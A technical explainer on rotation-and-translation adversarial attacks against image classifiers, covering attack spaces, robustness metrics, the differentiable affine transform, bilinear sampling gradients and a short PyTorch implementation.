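# Rotation and translation attacks on image classifiers: the affine transform, its gradient and the evidence on attack strength

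## What a rotation-translation attack is

A rotation-translation attack rotates a whole image and shifts it horizontally and vertically to make a classifier mislabel it, without adding noise or repainting anything. The result looks like a photo taken with the camera held a little crooked, and a person can still name the object in it. In an example from *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026), a network labelled a rotated milk can as a cocktail shaker. Researchers study these errors partly for security reasons and partly because crooked, off-centre pictures also occur without an attacker.

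### Classifiers, loss and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes a picture as a grid of numbers, computes a probability for each label on a fixed list, and picks the label with the highest probability. Most experiments on rotation and translation use three public collections of labelled pictures. MNIST holds handwritten digits of 28 by 28 grey pixels. CIFAR-10 holds colour photos of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories, such as dog, horse and truck, and ImageNet holds larger photos in many more categories. Each colour pixel has three numbers, so a CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Below, pixel values range from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness).

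The loss is a number that is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. It is 0.11 if the correct label gets a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it gets 0.01. Training adjusts the network's internal weights to lower the loss over many pictures. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to raise the loss. High loss and wrong answers usually go together, but Barbany Mayor (2020) notes in *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* that they are not the same. With ten labels, the classifier can be right when it gives the correct label a probability of 0.3 (loss 1.2), if every other label gets less, and wrong when it gives the correct label 0.45 (loss 0.8), if another label gets more.

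An adversarial example is an input altered so that a classifier mislabels it, although a person would still give it the original label. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) splits this definition into two conditions: the classifier labels the altered picture differently from the original, and the two pictures are "visually similar". A computer can check the first condition, but there is no agreed formula for the second because it would have to capture human perception.

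### The pixel rule and what it leaves out

Most research on adversarial examples fills that gap with a distance between pixel values. For an original picture $x$ and an altered one $x'$, the $\ell_p$ distance is

$$\|x-x'\|_p=\Big(\sum_i |x_i-x'_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

At $p=2$ this is ordinary straight-line distance. As $p$ approaches infinity, the distance approaches the size of the largest single change. The most common rule limits that change, so in an $\ell_\infty$ pixel perturbation no value may change by more than a small limit $\varepsilon$. The usual limits are 0.3 on MNIST and about 0.031 (8 of 255 brightness steps) on CIFAR-10.

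Now take one row of a picture, a white stroke two pixels wide on black, and slide it one pixel to the right.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shifted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Change | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |

Two values change by 1, the maximum possible. That is more than three times the MNIST limit and about 32 times the CIFAR-10 limit. If the stroke is 20 pixels tall, 40 values change and the straight-line distance is √40, or 6.3. A person still sees the same stroke. But an attacker could stay within the MNIST limit while raising every black pixel to 0.3 and lowering every white one to 0.7, which would leave a grey digit on a grey background.

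The same is true of real photos. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, examined two rotated and shifted CIFAR-10 photos, a dog that a network had labelled a cat and a horse it had labelled a truck. Both still looked like their originals, but at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each had changed, the largest by at least 0.87. Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, scaled, rotated and shifted every picture in the CIFAR-10 test set and found that none stayed within the pixel limits.

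The rule can also fail when the pixel distance is small. In one of their online studies, Sharif and colleagues changed about 4% of the pixels in pictures of digits, an amount comparable to earlier attacks, and people then picked the correct digit only 3% of the time. Pixel distance is therefore an unreliable measure of whether two pictures look alike. A classifier that withstands every permitted pixel perturbation is robust to those changes, but they include almost no rotations or shifts.

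### The attack space and the label

An attacker who may move a picture without limit can push the object out of the frame, and then the classifier's error means nothing. Researchers therefore fix an attack space, the set of angles and shifts the attacker may use. Rowe and colleagues write it next to the pixel rule. In slightly simpler notation, the two sets are:

$$\mathcal{A}^{\ell_\infty}(x)=\{x+\Delta:\ \|\Delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\}$$

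$$\mathcal{A}^{RT}(x)=\{T(x;t):\ t\in S\},\qquad S=[-\Theta,\Theta]\times[-D_x,D_x]\times[-D_y,D_y]$$

Here $t$ stands for one angle and two shifts, and $S$ is the set of all $t$ within the limits $\Theta$, $D_x$ and $D_y$. The function $T$ rotates the image by the angle and then applies the shifts. It is an affine transform, a map of the plane that multiplies by a 2-by-2 matrix and then adds a shift, and it has a gradient. An attacker using $S$ chooses three numbers, compared with 3,072 under the pixel rule on CIFAR-10.

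Engstrom and colleagues allow rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and translations of up to roughly 10% of the image size in each direction: 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 24 pixels on ImageNet photos 299 pixels wide. Black pixels fill any area left empty. Rowe and colleagues and Barbany Mayor keep the 30-degree and 3-pixel limits, and Barbany Mayor also allows shears of up to 20 degrees and scaling between 0.6 and 1.4. The rotation must be about the centre of the image, because rotating about a corner also shifts the object.

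These limits allow large changes. A 30-degree rotation moves a pixel at the edge of an MNIST image, 14 pixels from the centre, by more than 7 pixels. *Joint Adversarial Training* (2019) notes that the transforms are typically large enough to notice. The attack allows this because it requires only that the image's correct label stay the same. It fits what *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) calls a "content-preserving perturbation": the attacker may make obvious changes as long as, for example, a picture of a particular person still clearly shows that person.

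The attack depends on the assumption that every rotation and translation in the attack space preserves the true label. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (2018) notes that a model can't be expected to classify an altered image correctly if it no longer shows the same object. The assumption is hard to dispute for dogs and trucks rotated by 30 degrees. It also holds for the digits 6 and 9, the usual concern, because turning one into the other takes a 180-degree rotation. But a plus sign rotated by 30 degrees is closer to a multiplication sign than to a plus. The hour hand of a clock moves exactly 30 degrees in an hour, so a classifier that reads the time would be right to change its answer after a rotation of that size. Translations can likewise change labels that depend on position, such as which lane a car is in.

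A shift can also push a detail the classifier needs out of the frame, in which case the error is partly due to missing information. Engstrom and colleagues tested for this by placing each picture on a larger black canvas, so that no part of it could leave the frame. Their networks still misclassified many of the transformed pictures, so cropping cannot be the main cause of the errors.

### Who the attacker may be

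A white-box attacker has the whole model and can compute gradients through it, while a black-box attacker can only submit pictures and see the outputs, sometimes for a limited number of tries. In slides for the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev adds a gray-box category for partial knowledge. The level of access matters less for rotations and translations than for pixel perturbations. Gradient ascent requires the model, but anyone who can query a classifier can try a list of angles and shifts. Engstrom and colleagues found that ten random tries per picture produced errors on a large fraction of their test images.

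Rotations and shifts can also occur without an attacker. Barbany Mayor observes that carefully built pixel noise is unlikely to occur naturally, whereas anyone who takes the same picture from a different position produces a spatial transform. Some of the work therefore treats rotations and shifts as a reliability problem.

Gilmer and colleagues doubt much of the security case for studying adversarial examples. They looked for a real system whose attacker would need an undetectable change and found no compelling example. Somebody who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign, for instance, can knock the sign over. Visible changes that leave the content usable are more realistic by their standard. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing already crop the video or re-film a television screen to get past automatic copyright checks, and their viewers tolerate it. But a pirate has no reason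 to limit rotations to 30 degrees or shifts to 10% of the frame, so the standard attack space is best read as a laboratory convention.

### Three measures of accuracy

Let $C$ be the classifier, $S$ the attack space, and $t$ one choice of angle and shifts. For a picture $x$ with true label $y$, three quantities matter:

$$\text{unaltered: } \mathbf{1}[C(x)=y]$$

$$\text{random: } \Pr_{t\sim S}\,[C(T(x;t))=y]$$

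$$\text{worst: } \min_{t\in S}\ \mathbf{1}[C(T(x;t))=y]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. Averaging each line over a test set gives, in order, accuracy on unaltered images, accuracy under a random transform, and accuracy under the worst transform, which is called spatial robustness. An image counts toward spatial robustness only if the model classifies it correctly under every transform in the space, so spatial robustness cannot exceed accuracy under a random transform. It also cannot exceed accuracy on unaltered images, because the space includes the transform that leaves the image unchanged.

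Accuracy under random transforms can be much higher than accuracy under the worst transform. Engstrom and colleagues search a grid of 775 transforms, which combine 31 angles with 5 horizontal and 5 vertical shifts. If a network misclassified each picture in a test set under exactly one of these transforms, its accuracy would be 99.9% under a random draw from the grid and zero in the worst case. The gap is smaller for their ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which scores 93% on unaltered images, 61% under random transforms and 3% under the worst on the grid.

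Random transforms come from a fixed distribution that a developer can sample and train on, but the worst transform depends on the classifier and can change when the developer retrains it. Worst-case accuracy is also harder to measure. No search tries every angle, and a transform between two grid points may fool the classifier even if both neighbours fail, so the measured worst-case accuracy is an upper bound on the true one. Gilmer and colleagues make the same complaint about pixel attacks, where a weak search makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

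Terms vary between papers. For example, *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) reports "adversarial accuracy", the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under the worst shift on a grid. The grid includes shifts in whole or half pixels but no rotations.

### Where the attack came from

In *Manitest*, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) measured how far one must transform an image before a classifier's answer changes. An image's score is the length of the shortest path from the original to a version with a different answer, where length depends on how much the image's appearance changes along the way. A front-propagation algorithm searches for this path. On CIFAR-10, with translation, rotation and scaling allowed together, they could hardly tell the original from the transformed version for images with average or lower scores. For the images with the highest scores, the change was obvious, but they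 thought a person would probably still recognize the object. They made these judgments by eye, without testing volunteers.

They also found that classifiers with similar accuracy can differ in invariance. Two MNIST classifiers with error rates of 0.7% and 0.8% scored 1.7 and 2.1 for invariance to shifts, where a higher score means that the picture has to change more before the classifier's answer changes.

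The attack that most later work studies sets limits on the rotation and translation, then searches within them for the worst transform. It first appeared in a 2017 workshop paper by Engstrom, Schmidt and colleagues, *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice*, with experiments on MNIST alone. One target was a network from an earlier project, involving three of the four researchers, to train classifiers that withstand pixel perturbations. A search over rotations of up to 30 degrees and translations of up to 3 pixels found an error for practically every test image. The researchers concluded that deciding which changes to permit is "a critical design choice". The longer version, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2019, extended the experiments to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and added the attack that tries randomly drawn transforms.

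*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes a different spatial attack from the same period, which bends the picture by giving every pixel its own small displacement. For an MNIST digit, the attacker has to choose 28 × 28 × 2 = 1,568 numbers. The displacements have no fixed limit. Instead, the attacker minimises a sum of two terms, one that rewards a chosen wrong label and one that penalises neighbouring pixels for moving differently. Shifting the whole picture adds nothing to the penalty, because all the pixels move together.

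The bending is far harder to see than a 30-degree turn. Xiao and colleagues showed 93 online participants an original and its altered version side by side for two seconds. The participants picked the altered one as more realistic in 47% of trials, where 50% would mean that they could not tell the two apart. According to *Joint Adversarial Training*, the method lacks a direct limit on the deformation. This makes the strength of an attack awkward to state, whereas rotations and translations can be limited in degrees and pixels.

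*Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) calls rotation-translation attacks "global" because a single equation moves every coordinate in the picture. An attacker with only three numbers to choose can try a fine grid of combinations in under a thousand queries. With 1,568 numbers, even two values for each would give more combinations than any computer could try, so the attacker has to rely on the gradient.

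## Writing rotation and shift as an affine transform, and taking its gradient

To raise the loss by gradient ascent, an attacker has to know how the loss changes when the angle or either of the two shifts changes slightly. The classifier is a neural network, so the loss has a derivative with respect to every input pixel. Whether the pixels have derivatives with respect to the angle and shifts depends on how the computer redraws the image. If every step of the redrawing has a derivative, the attacker can use the chain rule to compute the slope of the loss with respect to the angle and each shift.

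Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial Transformer Networks*, built a transform with this property for a different purpose, to let a classifier straighten its own input. Their module has three parts: a small network that computes the transform's parameters from the picture, a grid generator that computes which position in the input each output pixel comes from, and a sampler that computes the pixel values at those positions. All three parts are differentiable, so ordinary training adjusts the small network without being given the correct angles. On MNIST digits with random rotations, adding the module to a convolutional network cut the error rate from 1.2% to 0.7%.

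Engstrom and colleagues use the grid generator and sampler for their attack. The attacker, instead of the small network, chooses the parameters to raise the loss.

### The rotation matrix and the shift

Put the origin at the centre of the picture and measure positions in pixels. Let $\alpha$ be the angle and $(d_x,d_y)$ the horizontal and vertical shifts. The content at position $(u,v)$ in the original then moves to

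$$\begin{bmatrix}u'\\v'\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}\cos\alpha&-\sin\alpha\\ \sin\alpha&\cos\alpha\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}u\\v\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}d_x\\d_y\end{bmatrix}.$$

The 2-by-2 matrix, written $R(\alpha)$ below, does the rotation. In most image software, $v$ increases downwards, so a positive angle turns the picture clockwise on the screen.

Adding a third coordinate that always equals 1 lets a single 2-by-3 matrix do both jobs:

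$$\begin{bmatrix}u'\\v'\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}\cos\alpha&-\sin\alpha&d_x\\ \sin\alpha&\cos\alpha&d_y\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}u\\v\\1\end{bmatrix}.$$

This matrix has six entries but only three free numbers, because the angle determines all four entries on the left.

The order of the two operations matters. The rotation comes first here, so a shift of (3, 0) moves the object three pixels to the right at any angle. If the shift came first, the rotation would also turn the shift, and at 30 degrees the object would end up 2.6 pixels to the right and 1.5 pixels down. The origin matters more, because rotating an MNIST digit by 30 degrees about the corner of the picture would also move the digit's middle by about 10 pixels.

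### Finding the source of each output pixel

The formula above gives the destination of each original pixel, but applying it directly would leave holes in the output. For example, if we rotate a picture by 30 degrees and round each destination to the nearest whole-pixel position, the four original pixels closest to the point that rotates onto (0, 3) land at (0, 2), (1, 3), (−1, 3) and (0, 4). Nothing lands at (0, 3), while some other positions receive two pixels. Rounding also destroys the gradient, because a tiny change of angle usually leaves the rounded positions unchanged.

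The remedy is to run the map backwards. For each output pixel, the program computes the position in the original from which to draw. Undoing the transform means subtracting the shift and then rotating by the opposite angle. With $p$ for the position in the original, $p'$ for the position in the output and $d$ for the shift,

$$p=R(-\alpha)\,(p'-d),$$

or, written out,

$$\begin{aligned}u&=(u'-d_x)\cos\alpha+(v'-d_y)\sin\alpha\\ v&=-(u'-d_x)\sin\alpha+(v'-d_y)\cos\alpha.\end{aligned}$$

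For an angle of 30 degrees, a shift of (3, 0) and the output pixel at (10, 0), subtracting the shift gives (7, 0). Rotating that by −30 degrees gives (7 cos 30°, −7 sin 30°), or about (6.06, −3.50), so the output pixel takes its value from the point 6.06 pixels to the right of the centre and 3.50 pixels above it. This example assumes a picture with an odd number of pixels per side, such as a 299-pixel ImageNet photo, whose centre is also the centre of a pixel. In MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures, the centre falls between pixels, so all pixel coordinates end in .5, but the method is the same.

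Libraries differ in which direction the matrix must run. In Kornia, a library for differentiable image processing, the warping functions take the forward matrix and invert it internally. In the machine-learning library PyTorch, *torch.nn.functional.affine_grid* follows Jaderberg and colleagues and requires a matrix that already runs from output to original. Passing it the forward matrix by mistake turns the picture the wrong way, which is harmless by itself for an attack whose angles run from −30 to 30 degrees. But the mistake also rotates the shift. At 30 degrees, an intended shift of 3 pixels along each axis can become 4.1 pixels along one of them, which is outside the attack space.

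### Normalised coordinates and pictures that are not square

Jaderberg and colleagues do not measure positions in pixels. They scale each axis so that the picture runs from −1 to 1 in both directions, which lets the same matrix work at any resolution. PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.grid_sample*, the function that does the sampling, uses the same scale. For a picture $W$ pixels wide and $H$ pixels high, the conversion from centred pixel positions is

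$$\hat u=\frac{2u}{W},\qquad \hat v=\frac{2v}{H}.$$

Here −1 and 1 mark the outer edges of the picture. A second convention puts them at the centres of the outermost pixels and divides by $W-1$ and $H-1$ instead. PyTorch's `align_corners` setting switches between the two. The default was pixel centres up to version 1.2.0 and is edges in later versions. Kornia's functions for warping flat images default to pixel centres.

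The grid and the sampler need the same setting. If the grid is built for edges but the sampler uses pixel centres, every sampling position's distance from the centre of a CIFAR-10 image is multiplied by 31/32. The output is then slightly enlarged and blurred even when the angle and both shifts are zero.

A picture that is not square needs one more correction, because applying an ordinary rotation matrix to its normalised coordinates distorts the object as well as rotating it. If the picture is 200 pixels wide and 100 high, 50 pixels is 0.5 of a unit horizontally but a full unit vertically. With a 30-degree rotation, the sampling point for an output pixel 50 pixels to the right of the centre should be 43.3 pixels to the right of the centre and 25 pixels above it. The uncorrected matrix puts it only 12.5 pixels above, which is a rotation of 16 degrees and a distance of 45 pixels from the centre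 instead of 50.

To correct this, convert the output position to pixels, apply the inverse map and convert the result back. The combined matrix is

$$\theta=\begin{bmatrix}\cos\alpha&\frac{H}{W}\sin\alpha&-\frac{2}{W}(d_x\cos\alpha+d_y\sin\alpha)\\[4pt]-\frac{W}{H}\sin\alpha&\cos\alpha&\frac{2}{H}(d_x\sin\alpha-d_y\cos\alpha)\end{bmatrix}.$$

The ratios $H/W$ and $W/H$ both equal 1 for a square picture, so code that leaves them out works on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but fails on a wide photo. In a PyTorch forum thread about converting matrices from another library, *Affine transformation matrix paramters conversion*, one user posted a formula that had the ratios in the rotation entries but not in the shift entries that depend on them, and another user corrected it. PyTorch's image library, torchvision, doesn't need the ratios because it applies the matrix to positions in pixels and then divides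 by half the width and half the height.

### Filling the empty border

A rotated square does not fully cover its original frame. After a 30-degree rotation with no shift, about 15% of the pixels in a square output, mostly in the corners, map to positions outside the original image, so the program has to give them some value.

PyTorch can fill the area outside the picture with black, repeats of the nearest edge pixel or a mirror image of the picture. Kornia also allows a colour of the user's choice. Torchvision does too, by adding a channel of ones to the picture and sampling it along with the colours. After sampling, this channel holds 1 inside the picture, 0 outside and a fraction along the edge. These values set the proportions for mixing the picture with the fill colour.

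The choice of padding affects the gradient as well as the classifier's accuracy. Gemfury's *GridSampler.h*, a copy of PyTorch's sampling code, contains the rules for sampling beyond the image's edge. With repeated edge pixels, moving a sampling point further out changes nothing, so the derivative in that direction is zero. With a mirror image, the derivative changes sign at the edge because moving outwards now means moving back into the picture. With black filling, the brightness falls to zero over the first pixel outside the frame and stays there. A photo with a bright background therefore has a steep brightness slope along its border, which contributes to the gradient along with the slopes inside the object.

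Engstrom and colleagues tested the effect of cropping by placing images on a larger black canvas. The settings in their code release, MadryLab's *Adversarial rotations and translations for CIFAR10*, place the 32-pixel image on a canvas 64 pixels wide. This is wide enough to avoid cropping, because after a 30-degree rotation and a 3-pixel shift the image's corners are at most 24.9 pixels from the centre along either axis, and the canvas extends 32 pixels.

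### Bilinear sampling

The point (6.06, −3.50) lies between pixels, so the original has no value there. Bilinear sampling computes one as a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels. Let $x_{nm}$ be the brightness of the original in row $n$ and column $m$, and let $(u_i,v_i)$ be the position from which output pixel $i$ draws. Jaderberg and colleagues give the output value as

$$x'_i=\sum_n\sum_m x_{nm}\,\max(0,\,1-|u_i-m|)\,\max(0,\,1-|v_i-n|).$$

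The first factor after $x_{nm}$ equals 1 when the sampling point is exactly in column $m$ and falls linearly to 0 one column away. The second does the same for rows. Although the sum runs over the whole picture, at most four pixels have a weight above zero, and the weights add up to 1 when the sampling point is inside the picture. In a colour picture, all three values of a pixel use the same position and weights.

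In the example, the sampling point is 0.06 of the way from column 6 to column 7 and halfway between rows −4 and −3. The brightness values in the table's last column are invented for illustration.

| Neighbour (column, row) | Horizontal factor | Vertical factor | Weight | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, −4) | 0.938 | 0.5 | 0.469 | 0.2 |
| (7, −4) | 0.062 | 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.8 |
| (6, −3) | 0.938 | 0.5 | 0.469 | 0.4 |
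| (7, −3) | 0.062 | 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.6 |

The output pixel gets a brightness of about 0.325.

Averaging also blurs the picture slightly. A white line one pixel wide, shifted by 1.5 pixels, becomes a line two pixels wide at half the brightness. The five grid shifts used by Engstrom and colleagues are evenly spaced from −3 to 3 pixels, so they include 1.5. A rotation-translation attack therefore moves the picture and slightly smooths it, unless the angle is zero and both shifts are whole pixels.

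Jaderberg and colleagues also give a formula for a simpler sampler that copies the nearest pixel, but it is useless for gradient ascent. As the angle changes, each output pixel stays constant until a different input pixel becomes the nearest, and then it jumps. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, even if the image changes a lot over a few degrees.

### The derivative and its kinks

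With bilinear sampling, the output changes continuously as the sampling point moves. Its derivative for a horizontal movement is

$$\frac{\partial x'_i}{\partial u_i}=\sum_n\sum_m x_{nm}\,\max(0,1-|v_i-n|)\times\begin{cases}0&\text{if }|m-u_i|\ge 1\\ 1&\text{if }m\ge u_i\\ -1&\text{if }m<u_i\end{cases}$$

and the vertical derivative has the same form with rows and columns exchanged. In words, the horizontal slope is the right neighbour minus the left neighbour, averaged over the two rows. In the example, brightness rises by 0.6 from left to right in the upper row and by 0.2 in the lower one. The point is halfway between the rows, so the horizontal slope is 0.4 per pixel. Going down, brightness rises by 0.2 in the left column and falls by 0.2 in the right one. The point is almost in the left column, so the vertical slope is 0.175 per pixel.

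*Linearized Multi-Sampling for Differentiable Image Transformation* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) points out that the derivative depends on the picture only through these differences between adjacent pixels of the original. A pixel two pixels away doesn't affect it, even if a slightly larger rotation would bring the sampling point there.

The slope jumps whenever the sampling point crosses a row or column of pixel centres. For example, if the shift stays at (3, 0) and the angle increases from 30 degrees, the sampling point reaches column 6 at 31.003 degrees. The horizontal slope is calculated from columns 6 and 7 before the crossing and from columns 5 and 6 after it. If both pixels in column 5 are black, the slope drops from 0.44 to 0.28 at the crossing. The brightness is still a continuous function of the angle, with a kink at that point.

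At the kink there is a slope on each side but no single derivative. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore use a sub-gradient, a value that stands in for the derivative at a corner. Their formula doesn't give a sensible one at whole-pixel positions. If $u_i=m$, it gives the pixel in column $m$ a factor of 1 and both of its neighbours 0, so the result is the pixel's brightness rather than a difference between two pixels. A program needs its own rule there. If it always compares the pixel at or to the left of the point with the next one to the right, it gets the right-hand slope.

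In the unaltered picture, every sampling point lies exactly on a pixel. An attacker who starts from zero angle and zero shift is therefore on a kink at every pixel, where the one-sided slopes can be badly misleading. At a white line one pixel wide on black, for example, the right-hand slope is −1 and the left-hand slope is +1. Engstrom and colleagues start gradient ascent from random parameters, which avoids the problem because a randomly chosen angle almost never puts a sampling point exactly on a pixel.

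PyTorch also has a bicubic sampler, which uses 16 pixels and has a continuous slope. But it can produce values below black or above white, so the attacker has to clip the result.

### The chain rule from the loss to three numbers

The remaining step is to connect the pieces. A change in the angle moves every sampling point, each movement changes the brightness of one output pixel, and each change in brightness alters the loss. Let $\mathcal L$ be the loss and write $g_i=\partial\mathcal L/\partial x'_i$ for its derivative with respect to output pixel $i$. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing derivatives in a neural network, finds all the $g_i$ in a single backward pass. For any parameter $t_k$, meaning the angle or one of the shifts,

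$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial t_k}=\sum_i g_i\left(\frac{\partial x'_i}{\partial u_i}\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial t_k}+\frac{\partial x'_i}{\partial v_i}\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial t_k}\right).$$

For a colour picture, the sum runs over the three colours of every pixel.

The only derivatives still missing are those of the sampling position, which follow from the inverse map. Differentiating with respect to the angle, in radians, gives a simple result:

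$$\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial\alpha}=v_i,\qquad \frac{\partial v_i}{\partial\alpha}=-u_i.$$

The sampling point moves at a right angle to the line that joins it to the centre, at a speed equal to its distance from the centre. For the shifts,

$$\frac{\partial(u_i,v_i)}{\partial d_x}=(-\cos\alpha,\ \sin\alpha),\qquad \frac{\partial(u_i,v_i)}{\partial d_y}=(-\sin\alpha,\ -\cos\alpha).$$

These are the same for every pixel. The first cosine has a minus sign because the map runs backward. To move the picture to the right, each output pixel has to take its value from further left.

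Putting everything together gives the full gradient:

$$\begin{aligned}\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\alpha}&=\sum_i g_i\left(v_i\frac{\partial x'_i}{\partial u_i}-u_i\frac{\partial x'_i}{\partial v_i}\right)\\ \frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial d_x}&=\sum_i g_i\left(-\cos\alpha\,\frac{\partial x'_i}{\partial u_i}+\sin\alpha\,\frac{\partial x'_i}{\partial v_i}\right)\\ \frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial d_y}&=\sum_i g_i\left(-\sin\alpha\,\frac{\partial x'_i}{\partial u_i}-\cos\alpha\,\frac{\partial x'_i}{\partial v_i}\right).\end{aligned}$$

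The values below are for the example pixel, which is 7 pixels from the centre after undoing the shift. The derivatives with respect to the angle are converted from per radian to per degree.

| Small increase in | Sampling point moves by | Brightness changes by |
|---|---|---|
| angle, per degree | (−0.061, −0.106) | −0.043 |
| horizontal shift, per pixel | (−0.866, +0.500) | −0.259 |
| vertical shift, per pixel | (−0.500, −0.866) | −0.352 |

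Each entry in the last column is the sampling point's movement in each direction multiplied by the brightness slope in that direction, then added together. For the horizontal shift, that is −0.866 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.175 = −0.259. We can check the first row by recomputing the pixel at 31 degrees. The sampling point is then (6.00, −3.61), and the brightness falls by 0.046, compared with a predicted 0.043. The small difference arises because the slopes change as the sampling point moves.

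Suppose $g_i=-2$ for this pixel, so that making it darker raises the loss. It then contributes +0.086 to the slope of the loss per degree, +0.52 to the slope per pixel of horizontal shift and +0.70 to the slope per pixel of vertical shift. Based on this pixel alone, a small increase in the angle or either shift would raise the loss. The attacker follows the sum over all the pixels, where contributions with opposite signs cancel.

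This sum is the main difference from a pixel attack. Both attacks start from the same $g_i$, but a pixel attack can act on each one separately, brightening one pixel while darkening the next. A rotation-translation attack on a CIFAR-10 picture has to add up 3,072 contributions for each parameter and then move all the pixels together.

The angle's slope also depends on how far each sampling point is from the centre, unlike the slopes for the shifts. A one-degree rotation moves the example pixel's sampling point by 0.12 pixels. It moves a point at the edge of an MNIST picture, 14 pixels out, by 0.24 pixels, and one at the side of a 299-pixel ImageNet photo by 2.6 pixels. The exact centre doesn't move, so a pixel sampled from there contributes nothing to the angle's slope. Because degrees and pixels are different units, the sizes of the three slopes aren't directly comparable, and Engstrom and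 colleagues scale their steps to the range of each parameter.

### What the gradient costs

Computing the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the transform and the classifier. The transform adds little computation. Jaderberg and colleagues point out that the sampler can read just the pixels near each sampling point instead of summing over the whole picture. For a CIFAR-10 picture, this takes about 12,000 multiplications by a bilinear weight, far fewer than the classifier needs.

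The transform has only three parameters, so an attacker can estimate the same gradient from six forward passes without access to the network's internals, provided the classifier reveals its probabilities. The attacker raises and lowers each parameter slightly and compares the losses. Doing this separately for each value in a CIFAR-10 image would take 6,144 forward passes.

### The construction in code

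The whole transform takes a few lines of PyTorch. Here `x` is a batch of images and `y` holds their labels. Each image has its own angle, in radians, and two shifts, in pixels.

```python
import torch
import torch.nn.functional as F

def transform(x, angle, dx, dy):
    H, W = x.shape[-2:]
    c, s = torch.cos(angle), torch.sin(angle)
    row1 = torch.stack([c, s * H / W, -2 * (dx * c + dy * s) / W], dim=-1)
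    row2 = torch.stack([-s * W / H, c, 2 * (dx * s - dy * c) / H], dim=-1)
    theta = torch.stack([row1, row2], dim=-2)       # one 2-by-3 matrix each
    grid = F.affine_grid(theta, x.shape, align_corners=False)
    return F.grid_sample(x, grid, mode="bilinear",
                         padding_mode="zeros", align_corners=False)

n = x.shape[0]
angle = torch.full((n,), 0.5236, requires_grad=True)   # 30 degrees
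dx = torch.full((n,), 3.0, requires_grad=True)
dy = torch.full((n,), 0.0, requires_grad=True)

loss = F.cross_entropy(model(transform(x, angle, dx, dy)), y,
                       reduction="sum")
slopes = torch.autograd.grad(loss, [angle, dx, dy])
```

The function `affine_grid` computes where to sample for each output pixel, and `grid_sample` does the bilinear averaging. The last line applies the chain rule backwards through both and returns three slopes per picture. Summing the losses keeps each picture's slopes separate as long as the model is in evaluation mode, where its output for one picture does not depend on the others in the batch.

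Torchvision's `affine` function can't replace this code in gradient ascent, although it would be shorter. It accepts the angle only as a plain number and converts the shifts to plain numbers, so no gradient reaches the angle or either shift. It also uses nearest-neighbor interpolation by default. It still works for random draws and grid search, which need only the transformed image.

### Six free numbers in place of three

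Some attacks drop the link between the entries of the matrix. In *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, Sun, Li and Lin start from the matrix that leaves the picture unchanged and add a free number to each of its six entries. Written from output to original, in the notation above, the sampling position is

$$\begin{bmatrix}u\\v\end{bmatrix}=\left(\begin{bmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}w_{11}&w_{12}&w_{13}\\w_{21}&w_{22}&w_{23}\end{bmatrix}\right)\begin{bmatrix}u'\\v'\\1\end{bmatrix},\qquad \max_{j,k}|w_{jk}|\le\epsilon.$$

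The entries $w_{13}$ and $w_{23}$ shift the picture, as before. The other four can do more than rotate it. In a rotation matrix both columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, which gives three conditions on four entries and leaves one free number, the angle. Without those conditions the attacker gains three kinds of distortion. Near the unaltered picture they are easy to tell apart:

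| Change in the entries | Effect on the picture |
|---|---|
| $w_{12}$ up, $w_{21}$ down by the same amount | rotation |
| $w_{11}$ and $w_{22}$ up together | uniform shrinking |
| $w_{11}$ up, $w_{22}$ down by the same amount | narrower and taller |
| $w_{12}$ and $w_{21}$ up together | stretching along one diagonal and squeezing along the other |

Changing $w_{12}$ alone shears the image, sliding each row sideways in proportion to its vertical position and turning a square into a parallelogram. This shear is an equal mixture of the rotation and the diagonal stretch in the table. "Shrinking" is correct even though the entries increase, because larger entries make each output pixel draw from further out in the input.

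The gradient is simpler because it contains no sines or cosines. The derivatives of $u_i$ with respect to $w_{11}$, $w_{12}$ and $w_{13}$ are $u'_i$, $v'_i$ and 1, and the derivatives of $v_i$ with respect to the second row are the same. However, the limit $\epsilon$ is harder to interpret. A rotation by $\alpha$ needs $w_{12}=\sin\alpha$, $w_{21}=-\sin\alpha$ and $w_{11}=w_{22}=\cos\alpha-1$. For 30 degrees these are 0.5, −0.5 and −0.134, so $\epsilon$ must be at least 0.5.

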